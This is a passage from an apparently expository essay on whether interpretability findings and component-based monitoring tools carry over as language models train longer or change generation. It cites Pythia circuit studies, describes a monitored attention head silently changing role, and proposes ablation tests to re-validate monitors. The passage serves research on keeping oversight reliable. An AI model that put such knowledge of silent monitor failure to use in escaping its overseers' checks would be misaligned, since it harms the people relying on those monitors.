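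Direct evidence on internals is mixed. The three-step algorithm in the Pythia models survived both longer training and a large increase in size, so an old explanation may well remain useful at that level of detail. But the same study shows that relying on particular components is risky. Someone monitoring the 160-million-weight model through the name-mover head that lost its role would have been watching the wrong head after 30 billion tokens, and the model's answers would not have revealed the change.

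Successive commercial models usually differ more than two Pythia models do. Developers may change the training data, the architecture and the later training that shapes a model's behavior, a stage that Tigges and colleagues did not study. Their results therefore give less reason to expect continuity between commercial generations than within the Pythia family.

A monitoring tool built for an old model needs to be tested again on the new one. Researchers can disable the component that the tool monitors and see whether the behavior changes as it did in the old model. If it does, the component still matters. If it doesn't, the new model may have lost the old mechanism or may have a second one that compensates. Queloz and Beckmann warn against assuming that the mechanism is gone, since a model can do a task soundly with one circuit in some cases and another circuit in others.
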